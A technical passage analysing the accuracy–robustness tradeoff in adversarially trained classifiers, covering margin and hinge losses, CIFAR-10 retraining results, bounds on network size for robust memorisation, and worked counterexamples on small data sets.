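The clean training accuracy is normally constant in a small enough neighbourhood of $\theta^*$, by the same continuity argument. After a small enough change in the parameters, the network still classifies correctly the unaltered training inputs it classified correctly before, and it still misclassifies the others, provided there is no tie between the logits. The assumption of random parameters rules out ties on unaltered inputs just as it does on altered ones. This counts against Gao and colleagues' conclusion that a region of this kind leaves room to increase accuracy.

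Unlike clean accuracy, clean cross-entropy loss changes continuously with the parameters. If its gradient at $\theta^*$ isn't zero and $\theta^*$ lies inside the box, a short step against the gradient lowers the clean loss without changing the robust accuracy. For example, suppose inputs 1 and 0.8 have positive labels, 0 has a negative one, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. With $w=1$, the earlier classifier with score $wx+b$ gets all three inputs right under every allowed change for any $b$ between −0.5 and −0.3. If we treat the score as the difference between the two logits, moving $b$ from −0.4 to −0.31 lowers the average clean cross-entropy from 0.488 to 0.478. Clean accuracy stays the same because the classifier was already right about all three inputs.

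Networks in $S$ can still differ in clean accuracy if they are further apart. Suppose the training inputs 0.44 and 0.48 have negative labels, 0.52 and 0.56 have positive ones, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. The class consists of all classifiers that answer "positive" above some threshold $t$. Ignoring ties at the ends of the intervals, the mistake counts are symmetric about $t=0.5$ and are as follows.

| Threshold $t$ | Robust mistakes | Clean mistakes |
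|---|---|---|
| below 0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.44 to 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.47 to 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.48 to 0.49 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

The lowest possible number of robust mistakes is two. If adversarial training returns $t=0.43$, moving the threshold by less than 0.01 changes neither the number of robust mistakes nor the number of clean mistakes (those on unaltered inputs). Moving it to 0.45 corrects one clean mistake without reducing robustness. The bi-level solution, at a threshold near 0.5, corrects both clean mistakes. But a training method that takes small steps would have to pass through thresholds with three robust mistakes to get there. A method that never reduces robustness would stop before 0.47 with one clean mistake left.

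The region in Proposition 5.1 is evidence that the upper level can lower the clean loss. Whether it can also correct the network's mistakes on training examples depends on how far the region extends and whether other parts of $S$ have fewer clean mistakes. The best candidate for a gain is a network that narrowly misclassifies some unaltered inputs and withstands attacks on other inputs by a wide margin.

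### Does margin-loss training give the highest robust accuracy?

To look for such gains in practice, one must start from a network with the highest robust accuracy, but gradient methods can't directly minimise the number of mistakes. Gao and colleagues rely on margin-loss training instead, based on their Theorem 4.4, which the previous section's linear classifier contradicts. The error is in the last step of the proof of their Lemma 4.3.

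The proof is right about attacks on a fixed network, and Robey and colleagues prove essentially the same result for an arbitrary classifier, though they don't count a tie as a mistake. Gao and colleagues also correctly show that the set of robust accuracies found across the class is the same whether the attacker maximises the margin loss or the number of mistakes. But this result doesn't establish their conclusion that the network with the lowest average margin loss has the best accuracy in that set. It shows only that some network attains the best accuracy, and that network need not be the one with the lowest margin loss.

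For the three inputs 1, 0.8 and 0, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, the average robust margin loss is $(-1.8w-b+0.9|w|)/3$, which is again smallest at $w=b=1$. To show what goes wrong, here are the losses on each input for that minimiser and for a classifier with a higher average loss.

| Classifier | Robust margin loss at 1 | At 0.8 | At 0 | Average | Robust mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
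| $w=1,\ b=1$ | −1.7 | −1.5 | 1.3 | −0.63 | 1 |
| $w=1,\ b=-0.4$ | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.17 | 0 |

Raising $b$ lowers the loss on each of two positive inputs and raises it by the same amount on one negative input, so the average keeps falling however badly the classifier does on the negative one. At $w=b=1$, the classifier gets the negative input wrong even without an attack. Loosening the parameter bounds to $\pm E$ doesn't help, because the minimum is then at $w=b=E$, where the classifier still gets that input wrong. A deeper network could fit these points more flexibly, but the step from margin loss to mistakes doesn't depend on the network's depth.

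Robey and colleagues avoid this by using two separate objectives. The attacker maximises the margin loss, while the designer minimises an upper bound on the number of mistakes, such as the hinge loss $\max(0,1+m)$, where $m$ is the margin loss. The hinge loss is never below zero, so high confidence on one input can't cancel out a mistake on another. If its average over the worst altered inputs is 0.1, the robust error is at most 10%.

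Minimising an upper bound on the number of mistakes doesn't guarantee the fewest mistakes either. With $w$ and $b$ restricted to $[-1,1]$, the lowest average hinge loss on the three inputs is 0.6, at $w=1$ and any $b$ from 0.3 to 0.5, and all of these classifiers get the negative input wrong. If the range is widened to $[-10,10]$, $w=10$ and $b=-4$ give zero hinge loss on every input, so any minimiser must do the same and make no robust mistakes. More generally, minimising the hinge loss gives the fewest robust mistakes when some network in the class classifies every training input correctly, with a margin of at least 1, under every allowed change. This doesn't settle what happens when robust mistakes are unavoidable.

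A surrogate loss is calibrated if minimising it at each input also minimises the error there. Robey and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute in which two groups of researchers claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models under attack, and a third group challenged the claim. The gap in the proof of Theorem 4.4 appears to have no published repair. It also affects the claim about robust accuracy in their Proposition 5.3, on training with a weighted sum of the two losses.

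### Retraining two networks on CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues tested whether two small convolutional networks could gain accuracy without losing robustness. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 with the robust margin loss at a radius of 8/255, then retrained it on the clean loss. To preserve robustness, they allowed the parameters to change by at most 1, 2 or 3%. They report results on 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so these are presumably training accuracies.

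| Largest parameter change | Network 1, clean (%) | Network 1, robust (%) | Network 2, clean (%) | Network 2, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.718 | 29.018 | 72.156 | 40.080 |
| 1% | 46.762 | 28.996 | 75.284 | 40.076 |
| 2% | 46.814 | 28.980 | 75.344 | 40.036 |
| 3% | 46.828 | 28.958 | 75.408 | 40.060 |

At the 3% limit, Network 1 gained 1.110 points of clean accuracy (555 images) and lost 0.060 points of robust accuracy (30 images). Network 2 gained 3.252 points (1,626 images) and lost 0.020 (10 images). Almost all of the improvement came with the first 1% of movement. At that limit, Network 2 classified 1,564 more images correctly and withstood the attack on only 2 fewer. In their text, Gao and colleagues give Network 2's clean accuracy gain at the 3% limit as 2.252 points, which doesn't match their table. They also put Network 2's largest change in robust accuracy at 0.02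 points, but it was 0.044 at the 2% limit.

Few designers would refuse this tradeoff. The gains also go beyond Proposition 5.1. Within a small enough neighbourhood, clean training accuracy would normally have stayed the same, so retraining must have found more accurate networks outside it, with nearly the same measured robustness. Strict priority, however, allows no loss of robust accuracy. If the original networks did have the highest robust accuracy, every retrained network in the table falls outside $S$, and the gains come from slightly relaxing the lower-level problem.

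We have little reason to think that the original networks were optimal. Gao and colleagues don't show that training reached the lowest robust margin loss, and even an exact minimiser of that loss need not have the highest robust accuracy. A network outside $S$ may be able to improve in both clean and robust accuracy. In the three-input example, moving from the margin-loss minimiser to $b=-0.4$ removes one clean mistake and one robust mistake. The CIFAR-10 gains may therefore come as much from a poor starting point as from differences among the most robust networks.

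The measured changes in robustness are also hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues don't name the attack they used or give its number of steps and restarts. Robey and colleagues compared a network trained with projected gradient descent (PGD) with one trained with BETA, their own attack, which maximises the margin separately for each wrong class. The PGD-trained network was more accurate against ten steps of PGD (46.74% to 45.67%) but less accurate against ten steps of BETA (43.64% to 44.54%). Even the estimates from strong attacks differ by more than the losses in the table. On nine leading networks, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack's. Retraining on clean loss could therefore have made the networks more vulnerable to a stronger attack without much change in the reported figures.

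Gao and colleagues report a single result for each setting, with no repeated runs from different random starts. They also don't report a control in which the network continues adversarial training under the same limit on parameter changes. If that control also gained three points of clean accuracy, the simplest explanation would be that the first round of adversarial training had stopped too early. A comparison with an ordinarily trained network of each design would be just as useful. Without it, the experiment can't show whether adversarial training lowered accuracy, or how much of any loss remains after retraining.

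## Robust memorisation and the size of network it needs

The better of Gao and colleagues' two small networks withstood the attack on only about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images. If some network in the class withstood every allowed change to every training image, there would be no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, as measured by training mistakes. Such a network can exist if the images are far enough apart, but a particular architecture must also be large enough to express it.

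A network memorises a training set if it gives every training point its correct label. It robustly memorises the set, at attack radius $\varepsilon$, if it gives every point its correct label throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around that point. The separation is the smallest distance between two points with different labels,

$$\lambda=\min\{\|x_i-x_j\| : y_i\neq y_j\},$$

in the same norm as the radius. Points with the same label can lie as close together as they like without affecting it.

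### Half the separation

No classifier, including a neural network of any size, can robustly memorise a training set once the radius reaches half the separation. If two points with different labels are at distance $\lambda$, their midpoint is $\lambda/2$ from each. The midpoint therefore lies in the balls around both points, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them.

When $\varepsilon$ is less than half the separation $\lambda$, it is enough to give each input the label of its nearest training point. An altered input within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ is at least $\lambda-\varepsilon > \varepsilon$ from any training point with a different label, so its nearest training point always has the right label.

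Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that some neural network does as well as this rule. If the labels are numbered from 1 to $L$, some continuous function equals the correct label throughout every ball, because balls with different labels don't touch. With enough neurons, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. If the error stays below one half, rounding the output to the nearest label gives the right answer.

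The networks in this proof output a single number $F(x)$ instead of one logit per class, but one extra linear layer can convert this number into logits. The layer gives label $k$ the logit $2kF(x)-k^2$, so the largest logit belongs to the label closest to $F(x)$. A more serious weakness is that the approximation argument gives no useful bound on the number of neurons.

### One bump for each data point

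Yu and colleagues therefore also build a network explicitly, for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and any radius below $\lambda/2$. Let $n$ be the number of input coordinates and $x^{(j)}$ the $j$-th of them. For each training point $x_i$, they define the bump function

$$h_i(x)=y_i-\frac{y_i}{\lambda-2\varepsilon}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ |x^{(j)}-x_i^{(j)}|-\varepsilon\big).$$

Each term of the sum is the amount by which coordinate $j$ differs from that of $x_i$ in excess of the radius. Inside the ball around $x_i$ there is no excess, so the bump has height $y_i$. Outside the ball it slopes down and eventually becomes negative. The network's output is the highest bump, or zero if all the bumps are negative:

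$$F(x)=\max\big(0,h_1(x),\dots,h_N(x)\big).$$

Suppose $x$ lies in the ball around $x_s$. The bump for $x_s$ has height $y_s$ there, and no other bump with the same label can be higher. A training point $x_i$ with a different label is at least $\lambda$ from $x_s$ in some coordinate. Since $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_s$, it is at least $\lambda-\varepsilon$ from $x_i$ in that coordinate, which exceeds $\varepsilon$ by at least $\lambda-2\varepsilon$. The factor in front of the sum makes the slope just steep enough that this excess lowers the bump for $x_i$ to zero or below. The output is therefore exactly $y_s$.

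For example, suppose the points $A=(-1,0.1)$ and $B=(1,0.1)$ in the plane have label 2, and $C=(0,-0.1)$ has label 1. Both $A$ and $B$ differ from $C$ by 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second, so the separation is $\lambda=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, we get $\lambda-2\varepsilon=0.2$, so the bumps for $A$ and $B$ are 2 minus ten times the total excess, and the bump for $C$ is 1 minus five times the total excess.

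Suppose the attacker moves $C$ to $(0.4,0.3)$, a corner of its ball. The second coordinate adds no excess for $A$ or $B$. In the first, the input is 1.4 from $A$, an excess of 1, so the bump for $A$ is $2-10=-8$. It is 0.6 from $B$, an excess of 0.2, so the bump for $B$ is $2-2=0$. The bump for $C$ is still 1, so the network correctly outputs 1. The table includes two other inputs.

| Input | Bump for A | Bump for B | Bump for C | Output | Label |
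|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3), in C's ball | −8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.3), in B's ball | −10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 3), in no ball | −29 | −29 | −12.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last answer is an accident of the numbering, since 1 is the label closest to zero. The construction guarantees nothing about inputs outside the balls. A linear classifier can also classify the three unaltered points correctly, but not all the inputs within this radius of them, as the next section shows.

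### The layers and their cost

ReLU neurons can compute the bumps and their maximum because

$$\max(0,|z|-\varepsilon)=\max(0,z-\varepsilon)+\max(0,-z-\varepsilon),\qquad \max(a,b)=a+\max(0,b-a).$$

The network handles the training points one at a time, with two layers for each. The first layer has $3n+1$ neurons: $2n$ compute the excess in each direction, $n$ pass on the input, and one passes on the running maximum $m$, the highest bump so far. The second has $n+2$ neurons: $n$ pass on the input, one passes on $m$, and one computes $\max(0,h_i-m)$. The last two outputs add up to the new value of $m$. For the input $(0.4,0.3)$, $m$ is 0 after $A$, 0 after $B$ and 1 after $C$. A ReLU neuron would replace a negative coordinate with zero, so the network first adds a large enough constant to every coordinate.

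Including the output layer, the network has width $3n+1$ and depth $2N+1$ for $N$ training points. Yu and colleagues count $(N-1)(12n+5)+2$ non-zero parameters. The three-point example needs width 7 and depth 7, and the formula gives 60 parameters. Counting directly from the layers gives 63, and for large training sets the direct count is about $8n$ per point instead of the formula's $12n$, so the formula is only approximate. The theorem assumes more than nine dimensions, but the construction doesn't use that assumption. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3072 numbers each, the formula gives about 1.8 billion parameters, spread over 100,001 layers. A network of this size is certain to suffice, but a much smaller one may also be enough.

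This network can also need large weights. As the radius approaches half the separation, $\lambda-2\varepsilon$ approaches zero and the bumps become steeper. At $\varepsilon=0.49$ in the example, the factor for label 2 is 100. The parameter bound $E$ may therefore exclude this network even if the architecture has enough layers.

For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid the steep slopes with a different network. Let the labels be $-1$ and $1$, and let $x_w$ be the training point nearest to $x$. The network outputs

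$$F(x)=y_w\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{2}{\lambda}\|x-x_w\|_\infty\Big),$$

and the sign of the output gives the label. This is the nearest-point rule again, with an output that fades to zero at a distance of $\lambda/2$. One such network works for every radius below half the separation, and its weights don't grow as the radius approaches that limit. It needs more parameters, on the order of $Nn\log n$ instead of $Nn$. Yu and colleagues leave open how to extend it to more than two classes.

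### Why a narrow network can fail

Memorisation without robustness takes far fewer parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a network of width 12 with about $\sqrt N$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can memorise any $N$ points that are bounded and a minimum distance apart. The input dimension must be at most of order $\sqrt N$, because every coordinate needs at least one weight.

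The network projects the points onto a line and divides them into groups. It stores the positions and labels of each group in the binary digits of two very large integers, and later layers extract these digits to find the label. Each weight needs about $\sqrt N$ bits, so the network saves parameters partly by packing more information into each one. The number of parameters can hardly be reduced further, because networks with $W$ parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most on the order of $W^2$ points. Memorising $N$ arbitrary labels therefore takes at least on the order of $\sqrt N$ parameters.

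A width of 12 isn't always enough for robust memorisation. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any width below $n$, there is a data set that networks of that width can't robustly memorise at some radius below half the separation. If the first hidden layer has fewer than $n$ neurons, the input can move in some direction without changing what any of these neurons receives. The output can't change either, because later layers depend on the input only through the first.

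Their data set includes the origin, with one label, and the $n$ points at distance 1 along the axes, with another, so the separation is 1. Suppose $n=2$ and the first layer has a single neuron that receives $x^{(1)}+x^{(2)}$. The attacker can move the origin to $(1/3,1/3)$ and the point $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1/3)$. The neuron receives 2/3 in both cases, so the network gives both inputs the same label and gets one wrong. Neither point has moved by more than 1/3, which is less than half the separation.

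Making the network deeper doesn't fix this, because the first layer has already lost the information. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst data set requires a width of at least 3072. Other data sets need much less. If the points with each label form a tight cluster and the two clusters are far apart, a single linear threshold can robustly memorise them, however many points and dimensions there are.

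Robust memorisation can also take more neurons than ordinary memorisation in networks with one hidden layer. With $N$ hidden neurons, these networks can memorise any $N$ distinct points, but Yu and colleagues construct data sets of $N$ points, with $N > 9$ and at least five classes, that they can't memorise robustly.

### How the cost grows with the radius

Robustness at a very small radius ought to be cheap, because the balls are then almost points. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, work out how the necessary number of parameters depends on the ratio

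$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda/2},$$

which is 0 for plain memorisation and approaches 1 at the limit of what is possible. (They use the word "separation" for $\lambda/2$.) Their main results are for the $\ell_2$ norm. They count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, and by that count the bump construction needs on the order of $Nn^2$ parameters instead of $Nn$.

If an architecture is to robustly memorise every set of $N$ points in $n$ dimensions at ratio $\rho$, they show, its number of parameters must be at least of the order of

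$$\big(\rho^2\min\{N,n\}+1\big)\,n+\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\sqrt n\Big\}\sqrt N .$$

The first term comes from the width of the first hidden layer and extends the argument about narrow networks. The data are again the origin and the $n$ axis points. If the first layer has $m<n$ neurons, at least one axis point lies within $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the set of directions that don't change the layer's output. The attacker can move the origin and that axis point by almost $\varepsilon$ each, changing their difference by almost $2\varepsilon$. The layer must still give the two altered inputs different outputs, so $2\varepsilon$ can be at most $\sqrt{m/n}$. The separation here is 1, so $\rho=2\varepsilon$ and the layer needs at least $\rho^2n$ neurons. The second term comes from counting labellings, as for plain memorisation, but a robust network must be able to produce the labellings of a larger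 set of points.

Kim and colleagues also construct networks to show what size is sufficient. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a separate term of order $n$ for the input weights. Its last two columns give both bounds for $n=\sqrt N$, at the upper end of each range.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Sufficient parameters | Sufficient if $n=\sqrt N$ | Necessary if $n=\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
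| up to $1/(5N\sqrt n)$ | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt n)$ | $N n^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$, with a small error | $N$ | $\sqrt N$ |
| from there to 1 | $N n^2\rho^4$ | $N^2$ | $N$ |

All three constructions begin by projecting the data into fewer dimensions. A suitable projection from $n$ to $m$ dimensions multiplies the distances between points by about $\sqrt{m/n}$ at worst, but the balls keep their radius. Differently labelled balls stay apart as long as $\rho$ is at most $\tfrac25\sqrt{m/n}$, so $m$ must grow in proportion to $\rho^2n$. The width grows with $m$, and the number of parameters in each layer grows with $m^2$, which explains the factor $n^2\rho^4$ in the last row.

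At small ratios, projecting the data to roughly $\log N$ dimensions is enough. The network then divides the projected space into a grid, numbers the cells, and memorises one label for each occupied cell using Vardi and colleagues' method. This works if the grid can be positioned so that every ball stays away from the cell walls. With $N$ balls to keep clear of the walls, the balls have to be very small, which is why $N$ appears in the denominator of the first range.

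In this first range, robust memorisation needs no larger a network than plain memorisation, up to logarithmic factors. For image data with $N=50{,}000$ and $n=3072$, the range is tiny, ending at a ratio of about $7\times10^{-8}$. The lower bound doesn't rise clearly above the size needed for plain memorisation until $\rho$ is around $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$. Between these two values, we can't tell from the bounds whether robustness requires a larger network.

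For the middle range, Kim and colleagues measure error as the share of a ball that the network mislabels, and they can make this share as small as they like. But an attacker needs only one mislabelled point, so a network with a tiny error may still fail to memorise the data robustly. Adding neurons with a discontinuous threshold removes the error. A construction by Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir also avoids it with an ordinary ReLU network, which Kim and colleagues calculate needs about $N+n$ parameters.

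The change is more abrupt in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For some data sets, the first hidden layer needs at least $\min\{N-1,n\}$ neurons once $\rho$ exceeds one half. Yu and colleagues had shown that a width of $n$ is necessary, but only for $\rho$ of at least 0.8 and data sets with more than $n$ points.

### Whether a chosen architecture contains such a network

The claim that deep networks can robustly memorise their data can mean that some network does so, that the chosen architecture contains such a network, or that training finds it. The separation of the data determines whether any such network exists, but gives little information about whether a particular architecture contains one. The necessary and sufficient bounds on network size are also far apart. An architecture that meets the sufficient bound is large enough for any data set, but a smaller one may still be large enough for the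 data at hand.

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of depth 2 and width 2, which has just two hidden neurons, can robustly memorise a given data set at a given radius. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this in polynomial time for every data set.

The proof turns a logic problem into a data set. Given $k$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each made up of six variables or their negations, the problem is to choose values so that every clause contains at least one true entry and one false one. Each variable gets a coordinate, and the sign of the network's weight on that coordinate represents the variable's value. Every axis has points at $\pm k$ with label 1 and at $\pm2k$ with label 2. With weights of $\pm1$, the two neurons can separate the labels on these points by switching on when the weighted sum is above $1.5k$ or below $-1.5k$.

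Each clause adds a point with label 1, whose six non-zero coordinates are $\pm k/4$. If the clause's entries are all true or all false, the weighted sum is $\pm1.5k$, and the slightest attack pushes it past the threshold. If the entries are mixed, the sum is between $-k$ and $k$. The radius is just under one half, so an attack can change the sum by a little less than $0.5k$, which is too little to push it past the threshold. These weights therefore give a robust memoriser whenever the logic problem has a solution. The longer part of the proof shows the converse, that any robust memoriser with two neurons yields a solution.

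By contrast, Yu and colleagues can construct their large bump network in polynomial time. Fitting the data is hard when the architecture is small and fixed. They don't know whether the hardness result extends to general architectures, so we can't infer from it how hard the problem is for the networks people use.

### Training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested large networks on CIFAR-10 with its labels replaced by random ones. Because the pictures gave no clue to these labels, the networks could only memorise them. The architecture was a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a standard image network, and the attack was projected gradient descent with ten steps and a radius of 8/255.

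They compared ordinary cross-entropy adversarial training with TRADES, which minimises cross-entropy on the unaltered images plus a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack. With the true labels, both reached almost 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, ordinary adversarial training failed to converge, while TRADES reached 99.80% clean and 99.55% robust training accuracy.

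The architecture could therefore come close to robust memorisation, at least against this attack, but ordinary adversarial training didn't achieve this. Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, other optimisers and other learning rates, but none helped. Ordinary adversarial training converged at a radius of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. A small change in the parameters can change which altered image has the highest loss, and so change the training gradient. TRADES starts more gently, memorising the unaltered images before the altered ones. For the first 25 epochs, its clean accuracy rose while its robust accuracy stayed flat. To test their explanation, Dong and colleagues changed the ordinary method to start with the clean loss and gradually shift the weight to the robust loss. Training then converged on random labels. Since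 the final objective was still the ordinary robust loss, this is good evidence that the way the network was trained, not its size, had prevented convergence.

TRADES still fell a little short of robust memorisation. It left about 225 of the 50,000 images open to attack, including about 100 that the network got wrong without any attack. Longer training might remove some of these mistakes. Others could be unavoidable, because random labels can reduce the separation between classes by giving different labels to two nearly identical pictures of a truck.

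Common ways to limit overfitting seem to reduce robust accuracy, although Dong and colleagues report that they don't significantly affect this ability to memorise. In their experiments, robust accuracy fell from 99.55% to 86.10% when they added random crops and flips of the images, and to 69.62% when they also penalised large weights. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% in both cases. Crops and flips create new versions of each image, which gives the network more balls to memorise, so some decline is understandable.

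At a larger radius of 16/255, TRADES still converged on random labels. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with the true labels. Dong and colleagues again attribute this failure to unstable gradients, but training results alone can't rule out that the network was too small or that some of the balls overlapped.

In the run with true labels at 8/255, TRADES reached 99.65% robust accuracy on the training images without any measures against overfitting. If the attack found a successful change wherever one existed, the lowest robust error in this class of networks is at most 0.35%. Clean error never exceeds robust error, so every network in the robust solution set also has a clean error of at most 0.35%, and the accuracy cost on these images is at most 0.35 percentage points. The same argument gives a much weaker limit of about 60 points for Gao and colleagues'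 better network, which has a robust error of about 60% at the same radius.

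## When the tradeoff must arise on the training data

It is easy to prove that there is no tradeoff in classification errors on the training data if the class contains a robust memoriser. The converse is false. A tradeoff in these errors need not arise when the class has no robust memoriser, and two training points are enough to show this. Gao and colleagues do not state a theorem that a tradeoff always arises in that case in the paper that sets up the bi-level problem. Yu and colleagues study how large a robust memoriser must be and how hard it is to find, not what happens to clean accuracy without one. The abstract of Gao and colleagues' 2023 overview lists results on robust memorisation and optimal robust accuracy, but none on a tradeoff.

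### What robust memorisation guarantees

Suppose some network in the class robustly memorises the training set. Its robust error is zero, the lowest possible, so every network in the robust solution set $S$ also has zero robust error. Each unaltered input lies in its own ball, so these networks have zero clean error too. The accuracy cost and the spread are therefore both zero, and clean training accuracy is the same whichever network in $S$ adversarial training returns.

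A similar argument limits the accuracy cost when robust memorisation fails. Let $\theta_o$ be the bi-level solution. Its clean loss is at most its robust loss, which is the lowest in the class, so

$$\text{accuracy cost}=C(\theta_o)-\min_\Theta C\ \le\ R(\theta_o)-\min_\Theta C=\min_\Theta R-\min_\Theta C .$$

This holds for any loss. If the loss is never negative, as with errors and cross-entropy, the drop in accuracy is at most $\min R$. The margin loss can be negative, so its bound needs both terms. The same inequality holds for every other network in $S$, so the bound covers the drop in accuracy and the spread together.

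The robust loss of any network in the class is at least the minimum of $R$, so we can use it in the bound without finding that minimum. If one network had a proven robust error of 2%, the drop in accuracy would be at most 2 percentage points.

The guarantee for errors doesn't carry over unchanged to cross-entropy, but a wide enough margin comes close. Suppose there are $L$ classes, and some network keeps the correct logit at least $m$ above every other logit throughout every ball. Its cross-entropy is then at most

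$$\ln\big(1+(L-1)e^{-m}\big)$$

at every allowed input, and the accuracy cost in cross-entropy can't exceed this. For ten classes and $m=10$ the limit is about 0.0004.

A somewhat wider margin also ensures that every minimiser of the robust cross-entropy is a robust memoriser. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and $m=13.4$, the worst-case cross-entropies of this network add up to less than $\ln 2$ over the whole training set. The sum for a minimiser is no larger, so each example's worst loss is below $\ln 2$ and the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the ball.

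The margin loss offers no such guarantee, as the earlier linear classifier with three inputs showed.

### Two points on a line

To test the converse, put a negatively labelled training point at 0 and a positively labelled one at $d > 0$. Let the attack radius be 0.5, and let the class consist of threshold classifiers, which label a point positive if it lies to the right of some number $t$. Whether the tradeoff arises depends on $d$.

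| Distance $d$ | Lowest robust error | Lowest clean error at that robustness | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the two points are 1.2 apart, the balls around them are the intervals from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 0.7 to 1.7. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 robustly memorises both points, so there is no tradeoff.

At distance 0.8 the balls overlap between 0.3 and 0.5, so no classifier can withstand attacks on both points, and the lowest possible robust error is one half. A classifier with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, say 0.6, labels the whole ball around 0 negative, so it withstands every attack there. It also labels the unaltered point at 0.8 correctly, although an attacker can push that point below the threshold. This classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error with no clean errors, so there is no tradeoff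 even though robust memorisation fails.

The choice within $S$ matters here because a classifier that always answers "negative" also has robust error one half, but its clean error is one half too. Adversarial training could return either classifier, and in this case the upper level of the bi-level problem can correct the clean mistake without increasing robust error.

When the two points are 0.3 apart, the ball around each contains the other. A classifier that withstands every attack on the negative point must therefore label the positive point, at 0.3, negative. Likewise, a classifier that withstands every attack on the positive point must get the negative one wrong. So every classifier with the lowest robust error gets one unaltered point wrong. A threshold at 0.15 gets both right, but an attacker can fool it on both, so its robust error is 1. Minimising robust error therefore lowers accuracy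 from 1 to one half.

A tradeoff arises only at $d=0.3$, though robust memorisation also fails at $d=0.8$. Failure to memorise robustly is thus necessary but not sufficient for a tradeoff in errors. The smallest distance, $d=0.3$, is also a counterexample to the remark in Gao and colleagues' introduction that the tradeoff doesn't hold for a loss measured on a finite training set. A more flexible network wouldn't remove the tradeoff in this case.

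### When a large network faces a tradeoff

The reasoning extends to any finite training set if the network is large enough and its parameter bounds are loose enough. Such a network can withstand all attacks on any group of training points in which no two points with different labels lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If two points with different labels are that close, their balls meet and no classifier can withstand attacks on both. To get the lowest robust error, the network must therefore protect the largest group that contains no such pair.

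The network can still classify unaltered points outside the group correctly. It has to get such a point wrong only if the point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a protected point with a different label, and so inside the protected point's ball. A large enough network therefore has no tradeoff in training errors if the separation is greater than $\varepsilon$. Robust memorisation needs a separation greater than $2\varepsilon$, so between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ it fails without any loss of clean accuracy, as it did at distance 0.8.

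Even a pair closer than $\varepsilon$ doesn't always force a tradeoff. Take inputs −0.8, 0, 0.3 and 1.1 with labels positive, negative, positive and negative, again with radius 0.5. Each outer point is 0.8 from its neighbour, so a classifier can protect at most one point of the left pair and one of the right pair. It can protect the outer two by predicting positive below −0.2 and negative above 0.5. It can then label the inner points correctly by predicting negative from −0.2 to 0.2 and positive from 0.2 to 0.5. This classifier achieves the best possible robust error, one half, and labels all four points correctly, even though the inner points are only 0.3 apart.

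Large networks face a tradeoff in training errors only if some oppositely labelled examples lie within the attack radius of each other, arranged so that no choice of which points to protect avoids the tradeoff. Smaller model classes can face a tradeoff for another reason.

### A tradeoff caused by the class alone

The bump network of the previous section robustly memorises the points $A=(-1,0.1)$ and $B=(1,0.1)$, with label 2, and $C=(0,-0.1)$, with label 1, at radius 0.4 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A linear classifier can't. Let its score be

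$$s(x)=w_1x^{(1)}+w_2x^{(2)}+b,$$

with label 2 when the score is positive and label 1 when it is negative. An attacker can change the score by up to $0.4q$, where $q=|w_1|+|w_2|$. The classifier therefore withstands attacks on $A$ or $B$ only if the score there is above $0.4q$, and on $C$ only if it is below $-0.4q$. The three scores also satisfy

$$s(A)+s(B)=2s(C)+0.4w_2 .$$

If the classifier withstood attacks on all three points, the left side would be above $0.8q$ and the right side below $-0.8q+0.4q=-0.4q$, which is impossible. A classifier that always outputs label 2 is correct on $A$ and $B$ under any attack, so the lowest robust error is 1/3.

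Every linear classifier that protects two of the points gets the remaining one wrong even without an attack. If it protects $A$ and $B$, then

$$2s(C)=s(A)+s(B)-0.4w_2>0.8q-0.4q\ge 0,$$

so it gives $C$ label 2. If it protects $A$ and $C$, then

$$s(B)=2s(C)+0.4w_2-s(A)<-0.8q+0.4q-0.4q\le 0,$$

so it gives $B$ label 1. Swapping $A$ and $B$ gives the same result for the remaining pair. Every linear classifier in $S$ therefore has robust and clean error of exactly 1/3.

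The horizontal line through the origin classifies all three unaltered points correctly, since two lie 0.1 above it and one lies 0.1 below. An attacker can move any of them across the line, so its clean error is 0 and its robust error is 1. The accuracy lost to robustness is 1/3 in the linear class and zero in the class of bump networks, at the same radius and on the same data.

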